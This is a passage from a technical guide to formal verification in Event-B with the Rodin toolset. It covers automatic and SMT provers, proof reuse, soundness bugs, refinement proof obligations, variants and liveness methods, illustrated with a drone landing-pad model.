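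Rodin's automatic mode runs a longer tactic of this kind, which includes time-limited calls to external provers. Engineers can edit this tactic, and sometimes need to. The *Rodin Platform 3.10 Release Notes* warn that on 64-bit Windows the Atelier B prover ML may run too slowly to finish within its limit, and offer a replacement tactic that allows it 800 milliseconds.

### The external provers

Atelier B supplies two provers built for the B method. ML applies rules from a library, and PP, the predicate prover, can translate set theory into simpler logic.

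SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are general-purpose programs that decide whether a formula can be true, using built-in procedures for arithmetic and equality. To use one, Rodin's SMT plug-in negates the goal and asks whether the hypotheses and the negated goal can all be true together. If they can't, the obligation holds. Most SMT solvers have no built-in set theory, so the plug-in replaces set operators with their definitions until little remains except statements about membership. Writing `M(e, q)` for "drone `e` is on pad `q`", the main parts of `land/inv2/INV` become:

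- inv2: `∀e,f,q · M(e,q) ∧ M(f,q) ⇒ e = f`
- grd2: `∀e · ¬M(e,p)`
- negated goal: there are two different drones, `e₀` and `f₀`, and a pad `q₀`, such that each drone is either on `q₀` already or is the drone `d` landing on `q₀ = p`.

The solver has to find useful instances of the "for all" statements. Applying inv2 to `e₀`, `f₀` and `q₀`, and grd2 to `e₀` and `f₀`, contradicts the negated goal in all four cases. Larger obligations may have hundreds of candidate instances. The solver returns "unknown" if it tries too few and runs out of time if it tries too many.

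*Integrating SMT solvers in Rodin* (Déharbe, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) describes this translation and its main benchmark. The team collected 2,456 obligations from textbook examples, academic papers, tutorials and industrial case studies, and gave each solver one second per obligation. Doubling the limit raised the number of proofs by less than 0.1%.

| Prover (versions up to 2014) | Proved, of 2,456 | Left unproved when added to Rodin and Atelier B |
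|---|---|---|
| Rodin's own simplifier | 1,169 | – |
| Atelier B | 2,260 | 196 |
| CVC3 | 2,218 | 61 |
| veriT with the E prover | 2,160 | 103 |
| Z3 | 2,094 | 92 |
| veriT | 2,051 | 94 |
| Alt-Ergo | 2,017 | 114 |
| All the SMT solvers together | 2,359 | 31 |

Atelier B was the best single prover, discharging 92% of the obligations. The SMT solvers were more useful as a supplement than their individual scores suggest, together cutting the obligations left for a person from 196 to 31. *SMT solvers for Rodin*, an earlier version of the study, reported a cut to one fourth. Both results probably overstate how well the provers do during modelling, because drafts contain false obligations that no sound prover can discharge. The sample may also favor Atelier B, since engineers adjust their models until their available provers succeed.

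These rates are out of date, as are those from the next upgrade, which used provers from around 2016. The benchmark, described in the Event-B wiki's *SMT Plug-in Performance*, gave every solver the same sequents and time limit and ran it within a version of Rodin's default tactic. According to the wiki's *SMT 1.4 Performance Results*, the new veriT left 46.1% fewer obligations unproved than the old one, CVC4 22.4% fewer and Z3 only 1.1% fewer, though Z3 remained the best SMT solver. With all the provers used together, including Atelier B, the number of unproved obligations fell by only 3.5%, because another prover could already discharge most of the obligations that the improved solvers gained.

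Interactive proof takes most of the time in ordinary modelling, according to *ADVANCE D3.4 Improvement of automated proof*, a report on the Event-B wiki from an EU project that ended in 2014. Even modest gains in automatic proof therefore matter. One industrial user, AWE, told the project that the SMT plug-in had increased automatic proof by 31%.

In June 2025 Rodin's developers were preparing a plug-in with newer solvers, including CVC4 1.8, Z3 4.14.1 and, for the first time, CVC5. According to the release notes for Rodin 3.10, the plug-in does not yet run natively on Apple's own processors, so users of those Macs who need it must install the Intel version of Rodin.

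### Why3 and ProB

Why3 gives many automatic provers a common input language. *Automating Verification of Event-B Models* (Stankaitis, Iliasov and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype that connects Why3 to Rodin, making 16 external provers available through one translation. The prototype proved some properties that had previously needed interactive proof, but the paper gives no benchmark figures.

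Translating the operators took little effort, and most of the work went into axioms describing what they mean. Different provers need different axioms. For example, some do better when the size of a set is defined by adding one element at a time, and others when it is defined by matching the set's elements with numbers. Too many axioms and hypotheses slow a prover down, so the plug-in scores each one by how much of its structure it shares with the obligation, giving more weight to rare patterns, and filters out those that seem irrelevant.

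ProB can act as a prover as well as a model checker. Its Disprover plug-in searches for values that make the hypotheses true and the goal false. If it finds some, the obligation is false. If it searches every possibility and finds none, it reports a proof. In ADVANCE's evaluation, ProB proved obligations that the other provers missed, particularly those involving finite sets whose members are listed in the model.

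ProB can't prove `land/inv2/INV`, though, because its search covers only one size of each carrier set (*Tutorial Disprover*), and M0 leaves the sizes of DRONE and PAD open.

### When a proof stalls

If the Disprover finds no counterexample to an open obligation, the engineer can do a few proof steps by hand and call the provers again on the simpler sequents that result.

**Select hypotheses.** Large models produce obligations with hundreds of hypotheses, and some provers see only those that Rodin or the engineer has selected. Hoang gives a small example in which the default selection is too narrow:

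`x ∈ ℕ, x ≠ 0 ⇒ y ∈ ℕ, x ∈ {1,2} ⊢ y + 1 ∈ ℕ`

Rodin selects the first and third hypotheses, but the proof needs the second. Once the user selects it, an Atelier B prover finishes the proof.

**Split into cases.** Automatic provers often avoid splitting, because the number of cases can multiply quickly. Hoang's example is

`a ≤ c, a ≠ 1 ⇒ b = a + 1, a = 1 ⇒ b ≤ c ⊢ b − 1 ≤ c`

Rodin's default tactic fails to discharge this proof obligation. If the user splits the proof into the cases `a = 1` and `a ≠ 1`, both are easy to prove. When `a = 1`, `b` is at most `c`. Otherwise, `b − 1` equals `a`, which is at most `c`.

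In `land/inv2/INV`, the engineer could usefully add the lemma `p ∉ dom(on⁻¹)`, which follows from grd2. The goal then reduces to showing that a function remains a function after gaining a pair whose first member was outside its domain. The engineer also has to prove the lemma, including its well-definedness.

The engineer **instantiates** a "there exists" goal by supplying an example, and a "for all" hypothesis by supplying a value to apply it to. In the proof of M0's deadlock-freeness theorem, in the case where some drone is parked, the engineer takes a pair `a ↦ b` from `on` and supplies `a` as the drone that can take off and `b` as its pad.

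Besides adding a missing guard or invariant, the engineer can change a correct model to make its proofs easier. For the first example, Hoang repeats the missing invariant as a theorem among the event's guards, where Rodin selects it automatically. For the second, he splits the event into two, one for each case. But the copied invariant can stop matching the original, and splitting an event doubles its obligations, including those that didn't need the split. Hoang proposes adding hints to the Event-B language instead, such as "split case using a = 1". He thinks a good hint should also help a reader understand why the model is correct.

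Stankaitis and colleagues instead store general lemmas outside the model. Suppose that a function assigns a number to every book in a library, and an event changes the number for one book. The proof that the result is still such a function works the same way for any two sets, so they state the lemma in that general form. An engineer can make a lemma available to one machine, a project or every model. They found that a suitable lemma made proofs through Why3 almost instantaneous, while Rodin's existing provers gained nothing until someone instantiated the lemma by hand.

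### Keeping proofs when the model changes

Engineers change their models constantly, and repeating every proof each time would be far too slow. Abrial and colleagues describe three checks that Rodin makes, stopping at the first that succeeds:

1. If the new obligation is identical to the old one, Rodin keeps the proof.
2. If it differs, Rodin keeps the proof as long as the goal and all the hypotheses that the proof used are unchanged.
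3. Otherwise Rodin replays the proof, renaming variables such as the `x`, `y` and `z` of step 4 where necessary.

If all three fail, the obligation needs a new proof. Rodin keeps an old proof that a person made, in case a later change makes it valid again, and the automatic provers replace it only if they succeed.

If the engineer replaces grd1 with a different condition on the drone, the proof of `land/inv2/INV` can be reused because it never used grd1, but the proof of `land/inv1/INV` cannot. Some SMT solvers also support this kind of reuse by reporting which hypotheses they used, and the plug-in then stores a rule containing only those. Without such a report, the rule applies only to the original sequent.

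The checks compare how formulas are written rather than what they mean. If the engineer merges inv1 and inv2 into one invariant that uses the partial injection symbol, the model's meaning stays the same, but inv2 no longer appears among the hypotheses, so old proofs that used it no longer apply. Stankaitis and colleagues report that engineers very often lose a large share of their manual proofs when they reorganise a series of models. Losing automatic proofs matters less because Rodin can run the provers again, which is a good reason to turn a manual proof into an automatic one even after it has succeeded.

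### What has to be trusted

Abrial and Rodin's other designers decided against building Event-B inside a general proof assistant such as Isabelle or Coq. That would have given it a stronger logical foundation, but they also wanted speed, immediate feedback and a notation familiar to engineers. As a result, the correctness of a Rodin proof depends on a lot of code.

The static checker and the obligation generator must be correct, because the provers cannot detect an obligation that the generator omits. The reasoners must also be correct, because the proof manager checks that a rule fits the sequent but assumes that the rule is logically valid. Maamria and Butler (2010), in *Rewriting and Well-Definedness within a Proof System*, warn that anyone who adds a rule in Java could make the prover unsound, so that it could prove false statements. For an external prover, both the prover and the translation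 into its language must be correct. Adding provers therefore increases both automation and risk, since one wrong answer is enough to discharge a false obligation.

Verdier, Voisin and Ait-Sadoune (2024) report in *What's new in Rodin 3.9 and the Theory plug-in* that Yannis Benabbi found an error in Rodin's own automatic rewriter. In rare cases involving nested set definitions, the rewriter could accept a false goal as proved. Version 3.9 fixes the error.

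Peter Riviere found another bug the following year, this time in the translation of datatypes for SMT solvers. Datatypes, which require the Theory plug-in, are types that users define by listing the ways to construct their values. The translation into set theory was wrong, so a solver could start from false assumptions. According to the *Proceedings of the 12th Rodin User and Developer Workshop, 2025*, Alt-Ergo appears to be the only solver that could have used the error to prove something false, and Rodin does not install it by default. M0 has no datatypes, so it was not affected. Rodin 3.10 fixes the bug, but anyone who used the Theory plug-in with Alt-Ergo should rerun the affected proofs.

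### Independent checks

One safeguard is to have a separate program check the finished proof. At the same workshop, Anne Grieu and Jean-Paul Bodeveix presented a plug-in, still in development, that translates Rodin's proofs into Lambdapi, a proof checker designed to support many logics. They define Event-B's operators in Lambdapi and prove theorems there that correspond to Rodin's rules. The plug-in follows Rodin's proof tree node by node and generates a Lambdapi proof with the same structure.

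External provers leave no proof steps to translate, so for those nodes the plug-in sends the sequent to another prover, Zenon Modulo, which produces a proof that Lambdapi can check. This would catch a false result from a faulty SMT translation, because Zenon Modulo would have to prove the statement itself. In June 2025 the work still had to cover about a hundred rules and well-definedness. Its test examples included several versions of Cantor's theorem.

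ProB's sequent prover, which Engels and colleagues published in 2026, reimplements the proof rules in Prolog. It has 3,705 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, compared with 27,580 in Rodin's Java version. It lacks 12 of the 659 rules, while Rodin lacks 71. A user can load an obligation from Rodin, choose each rule and export the finished proof back to Rodin, whose reasoners replay it. If the replay succeeds, two separate implementations agree on the proof.

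Rodin often can't check every step of a proof exported from ProB, because it performs many simplifications in one large step and can't replay ProB's smaller ones individually. The export marks these smaller steps as "reviewed", and Rodin accepts them without checking. Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel write in *An Event-B Sequent Prover in Prolog and ProB* that users also have to place the proof file in the Rodin project by hand. ProB's automatic search is still simple and mainly finds short proofs.

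Both projects take their obligations from Rodin, so neither would detect a mistake in the obligation generator. ProB's prover also uses Rodin's list of rules, so both provers could accept a proof that relies on an unsound rule in that list. Lambdapi offers a stronger check of the rules, because Grieu and Bodeveix must prove the theorems behind them before using them.

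## Adding detail by refinement

M0's landing rule is correct, but no real drone could follow it, because the guard `p ∉ ran(on)` refers to the true state of the pad, which a drone can't observe directly. The engineer therefore refines M0 by writing a more detailed machine, in which drones rely on permits that arrive by radio, and proving that this machine does nothing M0 forbids. M0 is called the abstract machine and the new one the concrete machine. M0's invariants also hold in the concrete machine and don't need to be proved again.

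### Replacing a variable

A small change of representation is enough to introduce the machinery. Suppose that each pad has a sensor that identifies the drone standing on it. The engineer could then replace `on`, which maps drones to pads, with a variable `occ` that maps pads to drones. Event-B users call this data refinement. The concrete machine needs a gluing invariant, which links the new variable to the old one:

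`on = occ⁻¹`

The concrete machine no longer has a variable `on`, but its gluing invariant can mention it because the proofs treat the two machines as running side by side. For every step of the concrete machine, the engineer has to show that M0 could take a matching step, after which the gluing invariant still holds. The new `take_off` looks like this:

```
take_off  refines take_off
  any p where
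    grd1:  p ∈ dom(occ)
  with
    d:  d = occ(p)
  then  occ := {p} ⩤ occ  end
```

The assignment removes the pair for `p` from `occ`. M0's `take_off` has a second parameter, the drone `d`, so the engineer has to say which drone takes off in M0's matching step. The line after `with`, called a witness, does this.

Without witnesses, each event would need one large obligation, to prove that some abstract parameters and new abstract values together satisfy the abstract guard, the abstract action and the gluing invariant. A witness supplies those values, and as Hoang explains, the obligation then splits into the three called GRD, SIM and INV.

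In the table, A, I, G and Q keep their earlier meanings for the abstract machine, whose variables are v and whose event parameters are x. The concrete machine has variables w, invariants J (including the gluing invariant), parameters y, guards H and before-after predicate R. W₁ is the witness for x and W₂ the witness for v′. V is a variant, and Γ stands for A, I(v) and J(v,w), which are hypotheses in every row.

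| Name | Sequent | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| GRD | Γ, H(y,w), W₁ ⊢ G(x,v) | the concrete event happens only when the abstract one could |
| SIM | Γ, H(y,w), R(y,w,w′), W₁, W₂ ⊢ Q(x,v,v′) | its effect is one that the abstract event allows |
| INV | Γ, H(y,w), R(y,w,w′), W₁, W₂ ⊢ J(v′,w′) | the machines still correspond after the step |
| WFIS | Γ, H(y,w), R(y,w,w′) ⊢ ∃x·W₁ (likewise ∃v′·W₂) | some value fits the witness |
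| NAT | Γ, H(y,w) ⊢ V(w) ∈ ℕ | a numeric variant is a natural number when the event can happen |
| VAR | Γ, H(y,w), R(y,w,w′) ⊢ V(w′) < V(w) | the event lowers the variant |
| FIN | Γ ⊢ finite(V(w)) | a variant that is a set is finite |

For the new `take_off`, the GRD obligation is to prove that `d ↦ p ∈ on`. By the witness, `occ` contains `p ↦ d`, so its inverse contains `d ↦ p`, and by the gluing invariant this inverse equals `on`. The WFIS obligation is to prove that some `d` equals `occ(p)`. Rodin omits it because an equation like this always has a solution. A looser witness such as `d ∈ ran(occ)` would need a proof that some drone is parked.

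SIM requires more proof when the abstract action allows several outcomes. In Hoang's course club, the abstract event opens any number of new courses, up to a limit. The concrete event opens a single course `c`, so the witness for the new set of open courses is `crs′ = crs ∪ {c}`. SIM then requires a proof that this set is larger than the old one and within the limit, which follows from the concrete event's guards.

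### Why M0's invariants carry over

These obligations support an induction much like the one for invariants. The initial states of the two machines correspond. Whenever the machines are in corresponding states and the concrete machine takes a step, GRD and SIM ensure that the abstract machine can take a step too, and INV ensures that the resulting states correspond. Every reachable state of the concrete machine therefore corresponds to a reachable state of M0, in which M0's invariants hold.

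The concrete machine may also have new events that match no event of M0. Each must refine `skip`, an imaginary event that is always possible and changes nothing. New events must not change any variable that the concrete machine keeps from the abstract one. According to the Rodin User Manual's *Proof Obligation Names*, the obligation for this has the label EQL.

Butler's *Incremental Design of Distributed Systems with Event-B* defines a concrete machine as a refinement of an abstract one, here M0, if every sequence of the concrete machine's events, with the new events hidden, is also a sequence of the abstract machine's events.

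### M1: permits as messages

The next machine, M1, gives the drones a landing rule they can follow. A controller keeps a list of free pads and sends a drone a permit for one of them. The drone may land on that pad once the permit arrives. After taking off, it returns the permit, and the controller puts the pad back on its list. M1 assumes that the radio eventually delivers every message.

M1 records this in five variables. `free` is the controller's list. `sent` contains the permits on their way to drones, as pairs of a drone and a pad, and `held` contains the permits that have arrived. `back` is the set of pads whose permits are on their way back. The fifth variable, `on`, is kept from M0. A new context adds the assumption that there are finitely many pads.

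```
CONTEXT C1  EXTENDS C0
AXIOMS  axm1:  finite(PAD)
END

MACHINE M1  REFINES M0  SEES C1
VARIABLES  free  sent  held  back  on
INVARIANTS
  parts:    partition(PAD, free, ran(sent), ran(held), back)
  oneSent:  sent⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE
  oneHeld:  held⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE
  glue:     on ⊆ held
VARIANT
  3∗card(back) + 2∗card(free) + card(ran(sent))
EVENTS
  INITIALISATION
    begin  free := PAD   sent := ∅   held := ∅
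           back := ∅     on := ∅   end

  grant  (new, convergent)
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ∈ DRONE
      grd2:  p ∈ free
    then  free := free ∖ {p}
          sent := sent ∪ {d ↦ p}  end

  receive  (new, convergent)
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ↦ p ∈ sent
    then  sent := sent ∖ {d ↦ p}
          held := held ∪ {d ↦ p}  end

  land  refines land
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ∉ dom(on)
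      grd3:  d ↦ p ∈ held
    then  on := on ∪ {d ↦ p}  end

  take_off  refines take_off
    any d, p where
      grd1:  d ↦ p ∈ on
    then  on := on ∖ {d ↦ p}
          held := held ∖ {d ↦ p}
          back := back ∪ {p}  end

  collect  (new, convergent)
    any p where
      grd1:  p ∈ back
    then  back := back ∖ {p}
          free := free ∪ {p}  end
END
```

Each pad cycles from `free` to `sent` to `held` to `back` and then to `free` again. The invariant `parts` states that a pad is always in exactly one of these places. Both guards of `land` depend on the drone's own state, namely whether it is already parked and which permits it holds. `grant` and `collect` involve only the controller and messages addressed to it, so M1 can later be split into separate components.

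M1 needs no witnesses, because `land` and `take_off` keep M0's parameters and M1 keeps the variable `on`. SIM is trivial because both events change `on` exactly as they do in M0. If `receive` also put the drone on the pad, Rodin would generate the obligation `receive/on/EQL`, which requires `on` to stay the same. The proof would fail because `receive` would change `on`.

The new invariants produce 15 INV obligations, if each invariant is counted only for initialisation and the events that change one of its variables. Some of the invariants are needed to prove each other. When a permit for `p` arrives, `receive` moves `p` out of `ran(sent)` only if no other drone has a permit for `p` on the way, so the proof of `parts` needs `oneSent`. The proof that `grant` preserves `oneSent` needs `parts`, which guarantees that a free pad has no permit on the way.

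### How a failed proof suggests the gluing invariant

Suppose the engineer has written M1 without the invariant `glue`. M0's `land` required an empty pad, and M1's `land` does not check this, so Rodin generates an obligation to prove that the pad is empty anyway:

```
land/grd2/GRD
  on ∈ DRONE ⇸ PAD,  on⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
  partition(PAD, free, ran(sent), ran(held), back),
  sent⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,  held⁻¹ ∈ PAD ⇸ DRONE,
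  d ∉ dom(on),  d ↦ p ∈ held
  ⊢ p ∉ ran(on)
```

The proof fails because no hypothesis connects `on` with the permits. In the state `held = {d1 ↦ p1}` and `on = {d2 ↦ p1}`, drone d2 is on pad p1 without a permit. If every other pad is free, all the hypotheses are true for `d = d1` and `p = p1`, but the goal is false.

The proof is missing the fact that every parked drone holds the permit for its pad, written `on ⊆ held`. With this fact, if some drone `e` were on `p`, it would hold the permit for `p`. By hypothesis `d` also holds that permit, and by `oneHeld` only one drone can, so `e` and `d` would be the same drone. This is a contradiction, because `e` is parked and `d` is not.

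The new invariant also constrains the rest of the design. If drones returned their permits on touchdown, `land` would remove the pair from `held`, and its obligation for `glue` would fail. The failure would reflect a real flaw, because the controller could hand out the pad again while the drone was still on it.

Sometimes the form of an unproved goal suggests the invariant. Butler refines a machine that outputs a constant N into one in which N processes each add 1 to a shared counter `x`, which the main process outputs once they have all finished. Rodin leaves the goal `x = N` unproved. By hypothesis, N is the size of the set PROC of all processes, and the set `Inc` of finished processes equals PROC. Butler replaces the constant N with `card(PROC)` and then PROC with the variable `Inc`, which gives `x = card(Inc)`. With this invariant, Rodin discharges every proof obligation. The invariant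 also explains why the program works, since the counter always equals the number of finished processes.

### Proving that the new events come to an end

A new event that refines `skip` can do no harm to M0's invariants, but it might happen over and over and keep the drones from ever landing. The engineer therefore marks the three new events of M1 as convergent, with the variant

`3∗card(back) + 2∗card(free) + card(ran(sent))`

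The weights count how many new events can still happen to a pad before a drone has to do something. A pad in `back` can go through `collect`, `grant` and `receive`, so it counts 3. A free pad counts 2, a pad whose permit is on the way counts 1, and a pad whose permit a drone holds counts 0. Each new event moves one pad one place along, so it lowers the total by exactly 1:

| Event | Change in the variant |
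|---|---|
| `collect` | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| `grant` | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| `receive` | −1 |

These are the VAR obligations. The one for `receive` again needs `oneSent`, because otherwise the pad could still be in `ran(sent)` after the permit arrived. The NAT obligation holds because the total is a sum of natural numbers. The sizes are well-defined because `axm1` makes the set of pads finite. With infinitely many pads, the controller could grant permits forever.

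With four pads, the variant is at most 12, which it reaches when all four permits are on their way back. So at most 12 new events can happen in a row before some drone lands or takes off.

The variant may also be a set, and then each convergent event must turn it into a strictly smaller subset. For M1, the engineer could use

`(back × {1,2,3}) ∪ (free × {1,2}) ∪ (ran(sent) × {1})`

which contains one pair for each new event that a pad still has ahead of it. `collect`, for example, removes `p ↦ 3` and leaves `p ↦ 1` and `p ↦ 2`. NAT no longer applies, and FIN takes its place. It holds because there are finitely many pads.

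Sometimes an event eventually stops occurring only because of something the model doesn't contain yet. The engineer can then mark it anticipated. Its VAR obligation requires only that the event does not increase the variant, and a later refinement has to make it convergent. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) uses a vending machine as an example. The event `pay` is anticipated when it is introduced, because customers can insert money without limit. Two refinements later, the machine has a limited capacity, and `pay` becomes convergent.

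### Returning unused permits

In M1, a drone that receives a permit and then flies elsewhere keeps the pad out of use for good. The obvious repair is a fourth new event:

```
give_back
  any d, p where
    grd1:  d ↦ p ∈ held
    grd2:  d ↦ p ∉ on
  then  held := held ∖ {d ↦ p}
        back := back ∪ {p}  end
```

It preserves every invariant and doesn't change `on`, so it refines `skip`. But it raises the variant by 3, and no other variant would work. Starting from the initial state, the events `grant(d1, p1)`, `receive(d1, p1)`, `give_back(d1, p1)` and `collect(p1)` lead back to the initial state. If each of them lowered a variant V, V would be lower on return than at the start, which is impossible because the state is the same. Marking `give_back` as anticipated doesn't help either, because the other three events would still have to lower V and an anticipated event may not raise it.

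The engineer could limit the number of returns. Suppose a variable `left` records how many returns remain, `give_back` requires `left > 0` and lowers `left` by 1, and every landing resets `left` to 5. Adding `4∗left` to the variant then makes all four new events convergent, since a return raises the rest of the variant by 3 and lowers this term by 4. With four pads, at most 32 new events can happen in a row. To keep customers from paying and asking for refunds forever, Schneider and colleagues similarly use a flag that allows a refund only after the machine has dispensed something.

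With this limit, a drone that needs to divert after the fleet has used up its returns cannot release its pad. If that is unacceptable, the engineer can leave `give_back` ordinary, which is Event-B's term for an event that may happen forever. The original variant still works for the other three events, but it now proves only that an endless run contains infinitely many landings, take-offs or returns, which might all be returns.

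### What refinement does not preserve

The standard refinement obligations limit what the concrete machine may do but never require it to do anything. If the engineer gave `land` the guard `⊥`, which is always false, its GRD, SIM and INV obligations would all be provable, because a false hypothesis implies anything. The machine would still refine M0, but no drone could ever land.

Schneider and colleagues give a less contrived example, a lift with two events, `top` and `ground`, where a `ground` eventually follows every `top`. A refinement adds the anticipated events `openDoors` and `closeDoors`, and the lift can move only when its doors are closed. Refinement allows the doors to open and close forever while the lift stays at the top, or to open and never close.

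Convergence rules out endless runs of new events. To rule out getting stuck, the engineer can prove relative deadlock-freeness, which means that whenever some abstract event could happen, some concrete event can happen too:

`Γ, (∃x₁·G₁) ∨ … ∨ (∃xₙ·Gₙ) ⊢ (∃y₁·H₁) ∨ … ∨ (∃yₘ·Hₘ)`

As with ordinary deadlock-freeness, the engineer states this as a theorem. For M1 it is enough to look at any one pad. If the pad is in `free`, `ran(sent)` or `back`, then `grant`, `receive` or `collect` can happen, respectively. Otherwise some drone holds the pad's permit. If that drone is parked, on this pad or another, it can take off. If not, it can land.

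Together, these two results mean that a run of M1 never gets stuck and cannot consist only of new events from some point on, so it contains infinitely many landings and take-offs. But d1 could make all of them while d2 waits, because d2 needs a permit to land in M1 and nothing obliges the controller to send one. In M0, d2 could have landed on any empty pad.

*The Unit-B Method* cites a survey in which 45% of the properties required of systems are liveness properties, so this gap matters. Researchers have proposed several ways to close it.

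### Temporal logic along a chain

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes whole runs. `G φ` means that φ holds at every point of a run, and `F φ` that it holds now or at some later point. For M0 with finitely many pads, one true property is

`G([land] ⇒ F[take_off])`

which says that after every landing there is eventually a take-off, though perhaps by another drone. If there were no more take-offs, the pads would fill up and M0 would get stuck, but M0 never gets stuck.

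Schneider and colleagues identify conditions under which such a property survives a whole chain of refinements. All events of the first machine must be ordinary. Every later machine must refine each event of the one before, and each new event must be convergent or anticipated, with no anticipated events left at the end. Their main theorem about such chains is that, for every run u of the last machine,

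`#(u ↾ C) = ∞ ⇒ #(u ↾ O) = ∞`

where `u ↾ C` is what remains of the run after deleting everything except the events that were convergent at some stage, and `u ↾ O` keeps only those that refine events of the first machine. In words, if the new events happen infinitely often, so do the original ones.

M1 satisfies these conditions. Removing the new events from a run of M1 therefore leaves an endless run of M0, so the property about take-offs also holds in M1. The property would fail if `give_back` were an ordinary event, because drone d1 could land on one pad and stay there while d2 received and returned a permit for another pad forever.

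Some properties do not survive refinement, even in a well-behaved chain. For example, "only `land` and `take_off` ever happen" is true of M0 and false of M1. The 2014 results therefore apply only to properties of a certain form. *Foundations for using Linear Temporal Logic in Event-B refinement* (Hoang, Schneider and colleagues, 2016) removes this restriction by translating the property as the model changes. If a refinement splits `selectItem` into `selectBiscuit` and `selectChoc`, a property of `selectItem` becomes a property of the two new events. The paper also covers properties about which events are possible in a state, such as "d2 can land", but these need an additional proof obligation during refinement because the standard obligations allow guards to become stricter.

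An engineer can check the LTL property once, with ProB, on the small abstract model. An older approach, in *Proof obligations for specification and refinement of liveness properties under weak fairness*, instead adds two proof obligations to every refinement for each basic liveness property. The refined system must reach a state where the helpful event is possible, and the other events must keep it possible.

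### Schedules in Unit-B

Neither convergence nor LTL alone can guarantee that d2 gets onto a pad, because M0 doesn't guarantee it. Hudon, Hoang and Ostroff (2020) discuss this problem in *The Unit-B Method*, using processes that take turns in a critical section, a stretch of code that only one process may execute at a time. In Event-B, they can use a weighted variant like M1's to prove that some waiting process always gets in. To prove that each individual process gets in, they would have to model a scheduler in detail, even if they only want to state the requirement at that stage.

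Unit-B is a separate method that combines Event-B's refinement with assumptions about when events happen. An event may have a coarse schedule, after the keyword `during`, and a fine schedule, after `upon`. If the coarse schedule stays true and the fine schedule becomes true again and again, the event must eventually happen. Events may also have indices, written in square brackets, and the assumption applies separately to each value of the index. In a version of M1 with a variable `waiting` for the drones that want to land, the controller's event could begin like this:

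```
grant [d]
  during  d ∈ waiting
  upon    free ≠ ∅
```

The standard assumptions of weak and strong fairness are special cases. Under weak fairness, an event that stays possible eventually happens. This isn't enough here, since other drones may keep taking the free pads, so that `grant` for d2 is possible only now and then. Under strong fairness, an event that is possible again and again eventually happens. This would suffice, but it combines the drone's continued waiting and the availability of pads into one condition, while Unit-B keeps them separate.

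To complete the proof for d2, the engineer also has to show that some pad becomes free again and again. This requires schedules for other events, including `land` and `take_off`. The schedule for `take_off` is an assumption about the drones, since no controller can free the only pad for d2 if a broken drone stays on it.

Refinement in Unit-B preserves these promises. Suppose the abstract event has schedules c and f, and the concrete one has c′ and f′. The engineer has to prove that

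- whenever c and f hold, c′ eventually holds, and so does f′;
- once c′ holds, it remains true at least until c becomes false;
- f holds whenever c′ and f′ do.

If the abstract event is due, the concrete event eventually becomes due and happens when the abstract one was supposed to. The schedules are still assumptions that a program has to make true in the end. In the paper's train station example, the fourth refinement does this with a queue that lets trains through in order of arrival.

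### Failure-divergence refinement

A third approach requires no new proofs. In *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025) adapt this kind of refinement from process algebra, a family of notations for communicating processes, and add an automatic check for it to ProB. They note that the liveness obligations Hoang and Abrial proposed in 2011 never became part of Rodin.

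A failure is a sequence of events together with the events that are impossible after it. The check compares failures only in stable states, where no new event can happen, because before that the concrete machine may still need new events to reach its next visible step. Once the new events are hidden, every failure of the concrete machine must also be a failure of the abstract one. The check also looks for divergence, which is a loop of only new events. If it succeeds, every sequence of events possible in the abstract machine is still possible in the concrete one.

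This result requires both machines to have finitely many states and the sequence of events to determine which events are possible next in the abstract machine. Without the second condition, if an abstract event `a` sometimes allows `b` afterwards and sometimes doesn't, a concrete machine in which `b` never follows `a` would pass the check despite losing that behaviour. Engineers can usually satisfy the second condition by turning a random choice inside an action into a parameter of the event.

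The check found faults in two published models. In a railway interlocking, which keeps trains on conflicting routes apart, a new event could repeat forever without changing anything. The abstract machine also allowed combinations of routes that the concrete one ruled out. Repairing the abstract machine reduced it from 81 states to 56. In a model of a dialysis machine, the event that sets the patient's values could also repeat forever, so the team allowed it only once. That check took about four seconds for a concrete machine with 16,968 states. Stock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only models ProB could explore completely, and that they had to restrict the search for the dialysis machine to make it finite.

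M1 would not pass. With two drones and one pad, either drone can land at the start in M0. In M1, once d1 has received the permit, no new event can happen and d2 cannot land. This isn't a fault in M1, since giving a pad to one drone means refusing it to the others. The current tool could not run this check, because it accepts only events that keep all the guards of their abstract versions, and M1's `land` drops one. The check suits steps that are supposed to remove no behavior, such as replacing `on` with `occ`. Convergence and schedules are better tools for steps that involve a decision.

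### Ordering the steps

Small refinement steps are easier to prove because, Butler argues, they produce many simple obligations, which the automatic provers can often discharge. He argues that this also makes the model easier to change. He warns that engineers rarely build a chain of refinements from top to bottom, although papers present it that way. Requirements change, a difficult step turns out to need an intermediate machine, or a failed refinement proof shows that the abstract machine was wrong.

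It also makes sense to separate steps that add requirements from steps that change the representation. The last of the three machines in Hoang's course club model adds no requirement and only replaces two variables with one, yet it accounts for about half of all the proof obligations. If M0 had replaced `on` with `occ`, the proofs about M1 would have had to use `occ` too. An engineer who changes the representation after the protocol has settled is less likely to have to repeat the proofs.

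When one abstract event becomes several smaller ones, the engineer has to choose which of them refines it. In Butler's example, the abstract machine writes a file to disk in one step. The concrete machine starts the write, copies pages one at a time to a temporary area and then ends the write. Only the last event refines the abstract one, and the others refine `skip`. An event that aborts the write can also refine `skip`, because the old file is still intact.

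Landing raises the same question, because M1 still treats it as instantaneous. A later machine could separate the start of the descent from the touchdown. If touchdown refines `land`, M0's invariant only prevents two drones from standing on the same pad. If the start of the descent refines `land`, then `on` includes descending drones, and the invariant also prevents two drones from descending to the same pad. The provers will accept either refinement, so the choice depends on which guarantee the operators need.

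Hudon and colleagues start with progress. Their first model of the train station has only trains that arrive and leave, and the requirement that every train eventually leaves. The next step adds the track layout, and the step after that is the first to forbid collisions. They argue that starting with liveness keeps the engineer from choosing guards so strict that the system is safe but useless. M0 and M1 started with safety instead, so nothing in them guarantees that d2 ever gets a permit.

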